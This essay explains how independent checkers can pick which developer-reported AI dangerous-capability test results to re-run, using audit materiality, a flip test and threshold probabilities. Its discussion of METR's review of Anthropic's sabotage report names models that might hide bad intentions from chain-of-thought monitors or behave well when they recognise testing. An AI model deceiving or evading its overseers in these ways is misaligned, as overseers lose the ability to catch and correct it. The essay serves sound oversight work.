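# How to choose which developer-reported AI evaluation results to re-run independently

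## What is a re-run, and why must a checker choose among results?

Before release, companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The companies run most of these tests themselves, and the scores help them decide how heavily to protect the model. An outsider who doubts a score can do a re-run, which means repeating the developer's test on the same model version. This outsider, called the checker, may be an auditor, a nonprofit evaluator or a government body.

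Re-runs take time and money, so a checker has to choose which results to repeat. It could start with the results that determine how the developer protects the model, those that fall just short of a danger threshold, or those that look odd. It could also choose some at random, so that the developer cannot predict which ones it will check. AI policy papers recommend repeating a sample of results but offer little guidance on how to choose the sample. Financial auditors, tax authorities and researchers who study replication have much more experience with that problem.

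### From a test score to a safeguard level

An evaluation result is a score or finding from one test of one model version, as the developer reports it. In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its new model could carry out cyberattacks. It gives the model 200 tasks, each a small computer system with a security flaw, and a program records whether the model breaks in. The model succeeds on 92 tasks, so the developer reports a score of 46%.

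The score depends not only on the model but also on the instructions, software tools, time per task and number of tries the developer gave it. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and it is meant to bring out the model's full ability. Poor elicitation lowers the score without making the model any less dangerous.

The developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold. Here the threshold is a score of 50%. The model scored 46%, so the developer releases it with the usual security and misuse protections. At 50%, the policy would have required closer control over who can use the model for security work and better protection against theft of the model itself.

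Real policies are rarely this precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies. In the paper's ideal policy, if a measured indicator of risk reaches a set level, a measured indicator of protection must reach a matching one. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and their thresholds often rested on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Where the wording is that loose, staff have to judge which safeguard level a score requires, so a checker first has to find out which scores they relied on.

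In the invented case, suppose the test software crashed on 12 of the 200 tasks and the scoring program counted all 12 as failures. A checker repeats the test without the crashes. The model solves 9 of the 12, and the other results don't change. The score is now 101 out of 200, or 50.5%, so the model needs the higher safeguard level. The original 46% was a misstatement, meaning a reported result that is wrong, whether by mistake or by intent. It was also material, because correcting it changes the decision.

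### Three kinds of outside check

Besides repeating a test, an outside checker can review its method or run a different test. Reviewing the method means reading the test design and scoring rules to judge whether the test measures what it should. In the invented case, a reviewer might object that a small system with one planted flaw doesn't test the long planning needed to attack a real company. The checker could also run a different test, such as an attack on a simulated company network, and see whether the result supports the same conclusion.

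These checks answer different questions. Only the re-run specifically checks whether the developer's number is right, and it can confirm the 46% exactly even if the test is bad. A different test may show that the model is dangerous after all, but if its result disagrees with the developer's, it won't be immediately clear whether the developer made an error or the two tests measure different abilities.

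The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, sorts outside assessments in a similar way. What it calls confirmation covers work within the developer's own approach, and has three forms:

- replication testing, which is a re-run of key evaluations;
- methodology review, which examines the design of the tests without running them;
- holistic review, which follows the reasoning from the test results to the conclusion that the model is safe enough.

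The Forum uses the word "robustness" for assessments with different methods, including attempts to get past a model's safeguards. It also counts outside experts who help a developer build or run its tests, though they add capacity and don't check a reported result.

The Forum says replication often exposes subtle but important problems. Outsiders who follow the documented procedure may find errors in how the developer carried it out, bias in the scoring, or scores that vary widely with small changes in the instructions. The Forum adds that a methodology review cannot catch errors of execution, and the crashed tasks in the invented case are errors of that kind. The Forum's members are the companies whose tests are at issue, so the admission carries some weight, but the Forum gives no case studies or counts from which to estimate an error rate.

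The Forum also describes which results assessors choose. When the risks are high and resources allow, they may re-run whole sets of tests with identical instructions and scoring. More commonly, they concentrate on results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a decision threshold. This is a useful description of practice, but a checker could not apply it as a rule, because the Forum does not rank the three criteria or explain what to do when the budget cannot cover them all. Its account of replication also gives no role to chance.

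Models respond differently from one run to the next, so a repeated score will seldom match the original exactly. A checker has to decide before the re-run how large a gap counts as a disagreement.

### The AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for outside checks. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At higher levels, auditors rely less on the company's own statements.

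| Level | Length | Access to the AI systems | Main technical work | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with some filters switched off | The auditor runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of test logs, all protections removable | The auditor repeats a sample of the developer's tests and attacks the system in more depth | About $1 million or more |
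| 3. High | Several years | Full access to all models and to training data | The auditor monitors models and computing use continuously | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, model weights and deployment settings | Several independent teams verify hardware and software against active deception | Several million dollars a year |

The authors call their cost figures loose and very uncertain. They recommend Level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and want developers of the most advanced systems to reach Level 2 soon. In January 2026, they thought Level 1 was achievable immediately and expected Level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year, given investment in shared methods and trade-secret protection. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

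Re-runs begin at Level 2, where the auditor is to "reproduce a sample of internal evaluations" to verify that the developer conducted them as described. Brundage and colleagues expect a Level 2 audit to detect sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, but not problems outside the sample. In describing Level 2, they don't specify how large the sample should be or how to choose it. This may be deliberate, since they want auditors to keep some freedom over methods.

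Suppose that the developer in the invented case reports 40 results and the auditor repeats four. The auditor might pick the four that are cheapest to repeat, the four nearest a threshold, four that the developer suggested, or four at random. What the auditor can conclude about the other 36 depends on how the four were chosen, and if the developer suggested them, the auditor can conclude almost nothing. Yet the paper's example of a Level 2 conclusion is that the auditors "independently reproduced the company's internal capability evaluations", with no mention of a sample. Someone who read that in an audit report would reasonably assume that the auditors had repeated every evaluation.

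### What company policies and laws require

Company policies give a checker little basis for demanding a re-run. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Independent oversight was largely missing, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero even on involving their own internal auditors. Companies also kept discretion for themselves with phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The scores cover only written commitments, and a company may do more in practice than it promises, but an outsider cannot demand a re-run based on a practice the company never promised to continue.

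The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models can meet their safety duties under the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool. A developer that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test the model in addition to its own testing. The developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed as safe, or if an early search found no qualified evaluator.

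That duty does not require the evaluators to repeat the developer's own tests; they may run different ones. The code's glossary does list reproduction by independent third parties as one of several ways to show that results are reproducible. The code also requires the developer to give the EU's AI Office at least five random examples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more. These examples show an official what a test looked like, but they are a weak check on the score. In the invented case, five tasks drawn at random from the 200 would include at least one of the 12 crashed tasks only about 27% of the time.

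The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, imposes a firmer duty on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2028, they must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The Act's audit section doesn't mention sampling or repeating tests. It requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to describe its methodology in the report. The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, which has rules on sampling, but how those rules would apply to tests of AI models remains open.

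An auditor could still find grounds for re-runs in the Illinois text. The audit covers compliance with the whole section, which requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Checking whether a published test result is true therefore seems to be part of the auditor's task, although the law excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The case for access is weaker, because the Act entitles the auditor to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit but does not expressly include the model, which is needed to repeat a test.

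A federal bill from July 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more explicit here because its audit provision covers systems and personnel as well as records. The bill would also create licensed verification organisations for the largest developers. It leaves the minimum requirements for their assessments to later regulations, which could include a sampling rule. In New York, a bill on the New York State Senate website proposed requiring developers to keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure. A later bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the article based on that proposal, so the older wording is not a reliable guide to current law.

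### Why a checker cannot repeat everything

Qualified people are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. A re-run may need both a specialist in the danger being tested, such as a biologist, and someone who can run the test software. The European code makes an exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator, which suggests that its drafters also expected a shortage.

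Computing power also limits how many results a checker can re-run. A model may work for hours on one task, and a test may contain hundreds of tasks with several tries at each. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* requires the developer to supply an adequate computing budget, with allowance for re-runs, so the checker depends on the company whose results it is checking. Tests also vary widely in the time and labor they need. A computer can repeat a multiple-choice test overnight, while a trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory work with a model's help needs new volunteers and weeks of supervision.

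A checker can repeat only the results for which it has the necessary access. A test of dangerous ability usually needs a version of the model with few or no safeguards, because otherwise the model refuses the tasks and its refusals look like inability. The checker also needs the exact instructions, tools and scoring rules. Developers may regard some of these as trade secrets or as too dangerous to share, and by release day they may have replaced the model version they tested.

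Time also limits what a checker can re-run. Under the European code, 20 business days is a suitable period for most evaluations, but a Level 2 audit takes months. Developers want to release a model soon after they finish it, and a re-run that ends after release cannot change the first decision about safeguards. Yearly audits on the Illinois pattern don't have to finish before release, but they may therefore find an error only after the public has used the model for months.

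A checker with four qualified people and 20 business days has 80 person-days available. If an average re-run takes eight person-days, the team can repeat ten of the developer's 40 results. If the team spends half its time on methodology reviews and its own tests, it can repeat five.

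## Which results matter most to the safeguard decision?

A checker who has time to re-run only five or ten of 40 results can start by asking, for each one, whether a different score might have led the developer to choose stronger safeguards. If the developer would have released the model with the same protections anyway, repeating the test has little value. Financial auditors make the same distinction when they decide which errors in a company's accounts matter, and they have written rules for doing so.

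### Materiality in financial auditing

An error in a company's accounts is material if it could change what a reader of the accounts decides. The IAASB's *Materiality in Planning and Performing an Audit* (2010), usually called ISA 320, is the international standard on the subject. It counts an error as material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. American auditors work from a Supreme Court definition, which the PCAOB's *AS 2105* repeats. Under that definition, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. (The PCAOB, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, sets the rules for auditing companies listed in the United States.)

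Under AS 2105, auditors must still set the materiality level as a specific amount of money when they plan their work, with lower levels for any accounts where a smaller error could sway an investor. The IAASB gives 5% of pre-tax profit as an example for a manufacturer. If the manufacturer made $10 million before tax, the auditor would start from $500,000.

The auditor then works to a lower figure, because errors of $100,000 or $200,000 can add up to more than $500,000. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320* (2025), the British edition of the standard, calls this danger aggregation risk, the probability that undetected and uncorrected errors together exceed the materiality level.

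By the late 1990s, some companies and auditors were using a rule of thumb that they could ignore errors below 5% unless the circumstances were egregious, such as theft by senior managers. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission described a company whose errors together overstated its net income by 4%. They wrote that its managers and auditor could not assume this was immaterial. They accepted a percentage as a first step, but wrote that exclusive reliance on one "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

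Their reason was that the size of an error doesn't show its effect. Suppose a company with $50 million in revenue lost $100,000 but reports a profit of $100,000. The error is only 0.4% of revenue, yet it turns a loss into a profit. Or suppose a bank lends to a company on condition that it holds at least $2 in cash and other short-term assets for every $1 of short-term debt. The company holds $1.98 and reports $2.01. Correcting the figure would reveal that the company has broken the loan agreement, and the bank might then demand its money back. The SEC staff list both kinds of error among those that can be material even when they are small. They also list errors that trigger managers' bonuses, hide a missed profit forecast or conceal an illegal transaction.

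When managers deliberately misstate profits, the SEC staff treat the intent as evidence that the error is material, because the managers presumably believe that investors would care about the difference. The staff were particularly concerned about managers who misstate earnings by an amount just short of a percentage threshold. Similarly, if a checker of AI test results announced that it would ignore any gap below five points, a developer could understate a score by four points without consequence.

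People can use judgment about materiality to excuse large errors as well as to catch small ones. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, examined correspondence between the SEC and companies about accounting errors. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers called the error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a large margin and in several periods. The managers usually admitted the size of the error and argued that it didn't matter. The sample covers only companies the SEC had written to, so it may not be typical, but it shows how flexibly managers can interpret materiality once an error is known. A developer whose score turns out to be wrong will have the same incentive to play down the error. A checker should therefore decide which results are material before re-running any of them.

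### The flip test

For a safeguard decision, a result is material if correcting it could change the safeguard level, however small the correction. In the invented case of the crashed tasks, a correction of 4.5 points was enough to change the level. With the same 50% threshold, a correction from 70% to 90% would be more than four times as large but would leave the level the same, because both scores are above the threshold.

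This definition applies an accounting idea to AI evaluation, where it has little track record but should in one respect work better. The PCAOB concedes that auditors ordinarily can't design procedures to find errors that are material for reasons other than size, since a small error might matter to an investor in too many ways. A safeguard decision has only a few possible outcomes, so a checker can search the results for the ones that would change the decision. The procedure has four steps.

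1. **List the results behind the decision.** These include the findings of experts and outside testers as well as scores from automated tests.
2. **Write down the decision rule.** The rule states how the results combine to set the safeguard level. If the developer's policy doesn't contain one, the checker asks the staff who made the decision and gets their answer in writing.
3. **Change one result at a time.** The checker turns a pass into a fail, or moves a score to the other side of its threshold, and leaves the rest alone.
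4. **See whether the safeguard level changes.** If it does, that result is material on its own. If no single change has any effect, the checker tries pairs and then larger groups.

None of this uses computing time, but it also leaves out how likely each error is. A score of 3% against a threshold of 50% can pass the flip test, even though it would take an extraordinary mistake for the true score to be above 50%. Checking how close a score is to the threshold helps separate plausible errors from far-fetched ones. Auditors also have a formula, the audit risk model, for taking likelihood into account when choosing what to check.

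### The same results under two rules

Suppose a developer gives its model three cyberattack tests. In Test A, the model tries to break into small systems with planted flaws. In Test B, it attacks a simulated company network, and in Test C, it looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. A model passes a test by showing the dangerous ability. The developer reports that its model passed A and failed B and C.

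In the first case, the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the model passes any one of the tests. The model passed A and failed B and C, so the developer applies the stronger safeguards. Only an error in A would change that decision, because the model would then have no passes and the usual safeguards would be enough. An error in B or C would just give the model a second pass.

In the second case, the policy requires stronger safeguards only if the model passes all three tests. The developer reports a pass only on A, so the model gets the usual protections. Correcting any one result would leave the model with either no passes or two, which is still too few, so no single result is material. But B and C matter jointly, because if both are wrong, the model has really passed all three tests and the developer has released it with too little protection.

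The model and its scores are the same under both policies, but no result is worth checking under both. A checker who chose A because its score was the most alarming would be right under one policy and would waste the re-run under the other. The table gives the answers for every number of passes.

| Reported result | Any one pass triggers stronger safeguards | All three passes are needed |
|---|---|---|
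| The model fails all three | Usual safeguards; each result is material alone | Usual safeguards; only errors in all three would matter |
| It passes A | Stronger safeguards; A is material alone | Usual safeguards; B and C are material jointly |
| It passes A and B | Stronger safeguards; A and B are material jointly | Usual safeguards; C is material alone |
| It passes all three | Stronger safeguards; only errors in all three would matter | Stronger safeguards; each result is material alone |

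The direction of the error matters too. In the first case, a false pass on A would burden the developer and its customers with protections the model doesn't need. In the second, false fails on B and C would expose the public to a dangerous model. The SEC staff care about an error that turns a loss into income "or vice versa", and a checker can also report errors in both directions, but if its job is public safety, it has good reason to look first for errors that make a model seem safer than it is.

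Joint materiality matters more when errors in two results could share a cause, because both results are then more likely to be wrong at once. Say that B and C each have a 5% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400. If the only likely error is a bug in software that both tests use, and the bug would spoil both, the chance is 1 in 20. Re-running B on separate software would then be valuable, even though B can't change the decision by itself, because a checker that found the bug would know to repeat C.

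Going through every combination of results soon becomes tedious, since 40 results make 780 pairs. But if the rule is clear, the checker can usually identify the groups that matter directly from it, as in the table.

Errors can also cancel out. Suppose that under the first policy the model had actually failed A and passed B. The safeguard level would still be correct, but the developer might have aimed its protections at the wrong ability. Similarly, the SEC staff say that accounts that materially overstate revenue are misleading even if an equal overstatement of expenses leaves profit unchanged.

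### OpenAI's ratings of GPT-6 Astra

Published decisions are harder to test because developers seldom give a complete rule. In one of the clearer cases, OpenAI rated its model GPT-6 Astra as Critical in cybersecurity in September 2026. It was the company's first model at that level, which ranks above High and requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

The written rule resembles the any-one policy. As OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI published four main pieces of evidence:

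- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.
- It far outperformed its predecessor on an in-house version with 20 newer flaws, and along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.
- In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.
- In the same series of tests, it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control.

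If the true ExploitBench score were 50%, the rating would probably stay the same. The test uses known flaws, while the first condition concerns unknown ones, and OpenAI had already discounted the score because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one that it recalled.

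If a human expert had supplied a crucial step in the browser attack, the operating system attack and the two new flaws would remain. The rating would probably survive again, though it would be harder to say that Astra could attack "many" systems. If an expert had also supplied a crucial step in the operating system attack, the case for Critical would look weak. On this reading, the two expert findings together matter to the rating, but the perfect score does not. This is an inference from the published evidence, since OpenAI says only that its investigation as a whole led to the conclusion. It also used other benchmarks and an outside tester, Irregular.

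OpenAI tightened its safeguards before it had settled the rating. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability. It introduced stricter security controls and paused any work on Astra that didn't yet meet them. When a developer applies strong safeguards until it can rule out the danger, a few alarming results are enough to keep them in place, so correcting one rarely changes the decision. The material results are the low scores that would let the developer relax its safeguards.

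Astra's low scores were in biology. OpenAI looked for Critical biological capability with four tests that rely on unpublished or held-out laboratory data, and it set an "indicative threshold" for each. For each test, the table gives the score closest to the threshold among the versions of Astra that OpenAI tested.

| What the model had to predict | Astra's score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
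| Which variants of a virus shell assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations affect a well-studied human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria and its host's DNA evolve together (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra scored below the threshold on all four biology tests. OpenAI's description of the tests gives a threshold for each but no rule for combining the results, and OpenAI expects to change both the methods and the thresholds. If crossing one threshold were enough for a Critical rating, an error in any one result could change the rating, but if Astra had to cross all four, the rating would change only if all four results were wrong. A checker therefore needs to ask OpenAI how the results are combined before choosing which biology result to repeat.

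OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) makes the first step of the flip test easier by putting the evaluations behind each rating and "additional informational assessments" under separate headings. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and placed a sister model, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). An error in the tests behind Sol's rating could mean that it belongs in the higher tier too. A checker should still look through the informational group, because the developer decides what goes into it and could put an inconvenient result there.

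On September 22, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores because of a configuration error in the original run. HealthBench grades answers to questions about health, so the error wasn't material to deciding whether Astra was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards.

### Saturated tests

A test is saturated when models do so well on it that it no longer separates those that need stronger safeguards from those that don't. For example, Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI has retired two older cybersecurity tests, which it had used to assess High capability, because they were saturated.

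Saturated tests are usually poor candidates for a re-run. If a model scores 98% and the threshold is 50%, the reported score would have to be 48 points too high to change the verdict. The model has probably passed several similar tests too, so if any one pass is enough to trigger safeguards, even an error that large wouldn't change the decision.

This can happen even when scores are well below 100%. TroubleshootingBench consists of 156 questions about laboratory experiments that went wrong. OpenAI set its threshold at 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. Astra scored 48.44%, yet OpenAI thinks the test may be approaching saturation and is considering retiring it. The card also gives a score of 63.46% after adjusting for questions that the model refused. Both scores exceed the threshold, so choosing one over the other wouldn't affect the verdict.

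The exception is a low score on a saturated test. If every recent model has passed and the new one fails, the developer might cite the failure as a reason for lighter safeguards. The result would then matter to the decision, so a checker should want to know whether the model really lacks the ability or the test went wrong. For the same reason, a checker shouldn't permanently drop a test just because one generation of models has saturated it.

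### When the decision is a matter of judgment

As tests saturate, developers rely more on overall judgment. For example, the third version of Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026, puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to a summary by hugobowne (*Section 2*).

In July 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because it judged that the model was not close to substituting for the company's own research scientists and engineers. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low". Re-running a benchmark would not have produced that change, which Anthropic attributed to uncertainty created by recent disclosures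 of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

The flip test does not work well here if the checker changes one score at a time. The judgment rests on all the scores, so changing any one of them will not reverse it. By this test no result is material, and a developer could argue against checking each score in turn even if all of them were wrong. The all-three policy had the same problem on a small scale, and here too the checker has to look for groups of results that matter together.

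One way to find the results that matter most is to apply the test to the claims in the developer's argument. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic's first claim was that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as acting on hidden reasoning without leaving traces. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company acknowledges many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A checker would learn more from repeating the tests behind that claim than from repeating tests that support an isolated point.

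The checker can also ask the people who made the decision what score on each important test would have led them to choose a different safeguard level. If they answer that no single score would have, it can ask which combination of scores would. If they can't name one, the tests apparently had little influence on the decision, and that is worth reporting.

These questions are best asked before the re-run, because a developer may not follow its written rule, and answers it has already given are harder to adjust afterwards. Thezvi notes that Anthropic has reworded some of its thresholds, and predicts that a leading company whose model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way would change the threshold or find a reason to disregard it. He also expects companies to act on an obvious danger that falls short of the formal threshold. This is one commentator's forecast, but it fits what Acito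 and colleagues found among managers who had already discovered an error.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is the best-documented attempt to sort evidence by its effect on a safety conclusion. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions they took on their own that would contribute to a later catastrophe. The argument rested on three claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals.

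METR graded each of its objections by how it would affect the report's main conclusion. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the conclusion. A significant issue created real uncertainty about a supporting claim but left the conclusion intact. A critical issue was likely to affect the conclusion, so this grade amounts to a flip test for arguments. In the final version, METR found nine minor issues, three significant ones and no critical ones, and it agreed that the risk was very low. An earlier draft contained 17 minor and six significant issues, many of which Anthropic then addressed.

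Two of the three significant issues stemmed from METR's concern that training might have taught the model to conceal bad intentions without stating them in its reasoning. If so, Anthropic would be less likely to catch the model by reading that reasoning. The model might also recognize when it was being tested and behave well, which would weaken Anthropic's tests of its goals. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of certain kinds of sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train later models. METR graded the issues separately, but a checker should treat the two related ones as a pair, as with two tests that share faulty software.

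As a minor issue, METR asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were different or wrong. METR raised this as a matter of clarity, but an answer would be much more useful than that to a checker choosing what to re-run, because it would effectively be the developer's own list of material results.

METR's most consequential finding came from a follow-up question. METR had given Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including several about how the company had trained the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers read this reasoning for signs of bad intent. If they also penalize the model in training for writing suspicious thoughts, it may learn to leave them out and act on them anyway. Anthropic first indicated that the training pressure on the chain of thought had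 been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The correction didn't change the conclusion, so by the strict test it wasn't material. It did weaken the evidence for the second of the three claims, where METR's main disagreement lay. No re-run would have uncovered it, because it concerned a fact about training rather than a test score. A checker's list of the evidence behind a decision should include the developer's statements about how it trained and monitored the model, even though checking them requires documents and interviews.

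METR could verify only part of what Anthropic told it. It had permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers to the checklist, but had spoken to only one by publication. It also couldn't directly confirm Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on METR's own collection of AI misbehavior, but decided against it because the examples didn't match what the software was meant to detect.

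In a review of Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak without further analysis. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, evidence that a checker working before release doesn't have.

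## Should results just below a threshold be re-run first?

The flip test can identify more material results than a checker can re-run, and the obvious way to choose among them is to start with the scores closest to their thresholds. Small errors are more common than large ones, and near the threshold a small error is enough to change the decision. A developer that wants to avoid stronger safeguards also gains most from a score just below the threshold, because lowering the score by a few points lets it avoid them entirely.

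Both arguments are good, but the checker needs a better measure of closeness than percentage points. When a result is three points short of its threshold, it can be almost certain that the true score is below the threshold, while for a result 12 points short, it can be quite possible that the true score is above it.

### The chance that the true score reaches the threshold

A developer reports a score of s on an evaluation with threshold T. The true score is the share of tasks of this kind that the model could solve if someone elicited its full ability. It is probably higher than s, because the developer's instructions and tools are rarely the best possible. If b is the expected gain from better elicitation, the best estimate of the true score is s + b.

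That estimate is uncertain. The tasks are only a sample of those the developer could have written, and b is partly a guess. Let σ (sigma) be the standard deviation that covers all this uncertainty together. The threshold then lies (T − s − b)/σ standard deviations above the best estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, the chance that the true score reaches the threshold is

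P = 1 − Φ((T − s − b)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its middle. Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is about 84%.

In the invented cyberattack test, the model solved 46% of 200 tasks and the threshold was 50%. The standard deviation from sampling alone is √(0.46 × 0.54 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points, so the threshold is about 1.1 standard deviations above the reported score. If the elicitation was perfect, there is about a 13% chance that the true score reaches the threshold. If the model had scored 30%, the threshold would be more than six standard deviations away and that chance would be less than one in a billion.

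Now suppose better elicitation would add five points on average. The best estimate for the first score becomes 51%, which is over the threshold, and the chance rises to 61%. If the gain is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 10 points, σ becomes √(3.5² + 10²), or 10.6 points, because independent uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares.

| What the checker allows for | Reported 46% | Reported 30% |
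|---|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 13% | Almost zero |
| An expected elicitation gain of 5 points as well | 61% | Almost zero |
| 10 points of uncertainty about that gain as well | 54% | 8% |

The added uncertainty hardly changes the chance for the first result, which was already close to 50%, but it raises the chance for the second from about two in a million to one in 13. The five and ten points are invented, and a checker would have to estimate them from evidence such as how much the score rose when the developer gave the model more tries or better tools. If the developer never tried anything like this, σ should be large.

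The score closest to a threshold may be a poor choice to re-run first, because distance from a threshold has to be measured in units of total uncertainty. Suppose a model scores 47% on a multiple-choice test with 2,000 questions, where elicitation adds only one point of uncertainty. It also scores 38% on a test with 50 long hacking tasks, where elicitation adds 10 points. Both thresholds are 50%, and the checker expects neither score to rise on average in a re-run. The first score is three points short but two standard deviations away, so the chance that the true score reaches the threshold is about 2%. The second is 12 points short but only one standard deviation away, so the chance is 16%. A checker who ranked the results by percentage points would wrongly re-run the multiple-choice test first.

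That uncertainty can be very large for the most capable models, because tests contain few tasks hard enough for them. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measuring length by how long a human would need. The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, and that METR called its measurements in that range "unstable". If a model solved three of five such tasks, the standard deviation of its success rate from sampling alone would be 22 percentage points. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reports that Joel Becker of METR, with the very wide range for Claude Opus 4.6 in mind, said the group was increasingly nervous about the figures it publishes.

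### What a re-run near the threshold can settle

The 54% in the table is not the chance that a re-run will find an error. If the checker repeats the developer's instructions and tools exactly, it will catch mistakes such as the crashed tasks and average out some of the random variation between runs. But it will also repeat any weakness in the elicitation, and because it uses the same 200 tasks, it can't tell whether they happened to be unusually hard for this model.

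A checker who wants to know whether the true score is above 50% has to do more. They can first repeat the test exactly to see whether the reported number is right, then estimate b by giving the same model the same tasks with better tools and more tries. They may also need more tasks, because reducing the sampling error to two points, half the gap between 46% and 50%, would take about 620.

Applying stronger safeguards can be more urgent than a re-run. If a model has more likely than not crossed a threshold, a cautious developer would apply them at once and let the checker find out later whether they were necessary. OpenAI did much the same with Astra in August.

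### The temptation to land just below

A developer can get below a threshold without inventing a number, by running a test several times with slightly different settings and reporting the lowest score. Suppose the threshold is 50%, a model's true score is 51%, and each run uses a fresh set of 200 tasks. A single run will score below 50% a little under 40% of the time, but the lowest of four runs will do so about 85% of the time. If the true score is 60%, the lowest of four runs will fall below 50% less than 1% of the time. Selective reporting therefore helps only near the threshold, and a developer could do it partly without meaning to, by checking for faults only in runs that scored too high.

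Researchers in other fields have found that results cluster on the favorable side of a cutoff. In *Earnings Management to Avoid Earnings Decreases and Losses* (1997), Burgstahler and Dichev plotted the yearly earnings of American companies as a share of their market value. Without manipulation, small losses should be about as common as small profits. They found too few small losses and too many small profits, and estimated that 30% to 44% of companies that would otherwise have had a small loss adjusted their accounts to show a profit. Durtschi and Easton later argued that much of the jump at zero could come from dividing earnings by market value and from the way researchers chose the companies. Companies still have an incentive to avoid reporting a loss, but the size of the effect is in doubt.

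In economics, a result conventionally counts as significant when its p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as striking if there were no real effect, is below 0.05. In *Star Wars: The Empirics Strike Back*, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) collected about 50,000 tests from three leading economics journals and found a shortage of p-values between 0.10 and 0.25 and a surplus just below 0.05. They inferred that researchers had chosen among possible analyses until one reached significance, because journals' preference for significant results couldn't explain the whole pattern. They estimated that this accounts for 10% to 20% of the results that just passed. Most of these researchers probably didn't think they were cheating, which makes the comparison with AI developers more apt.

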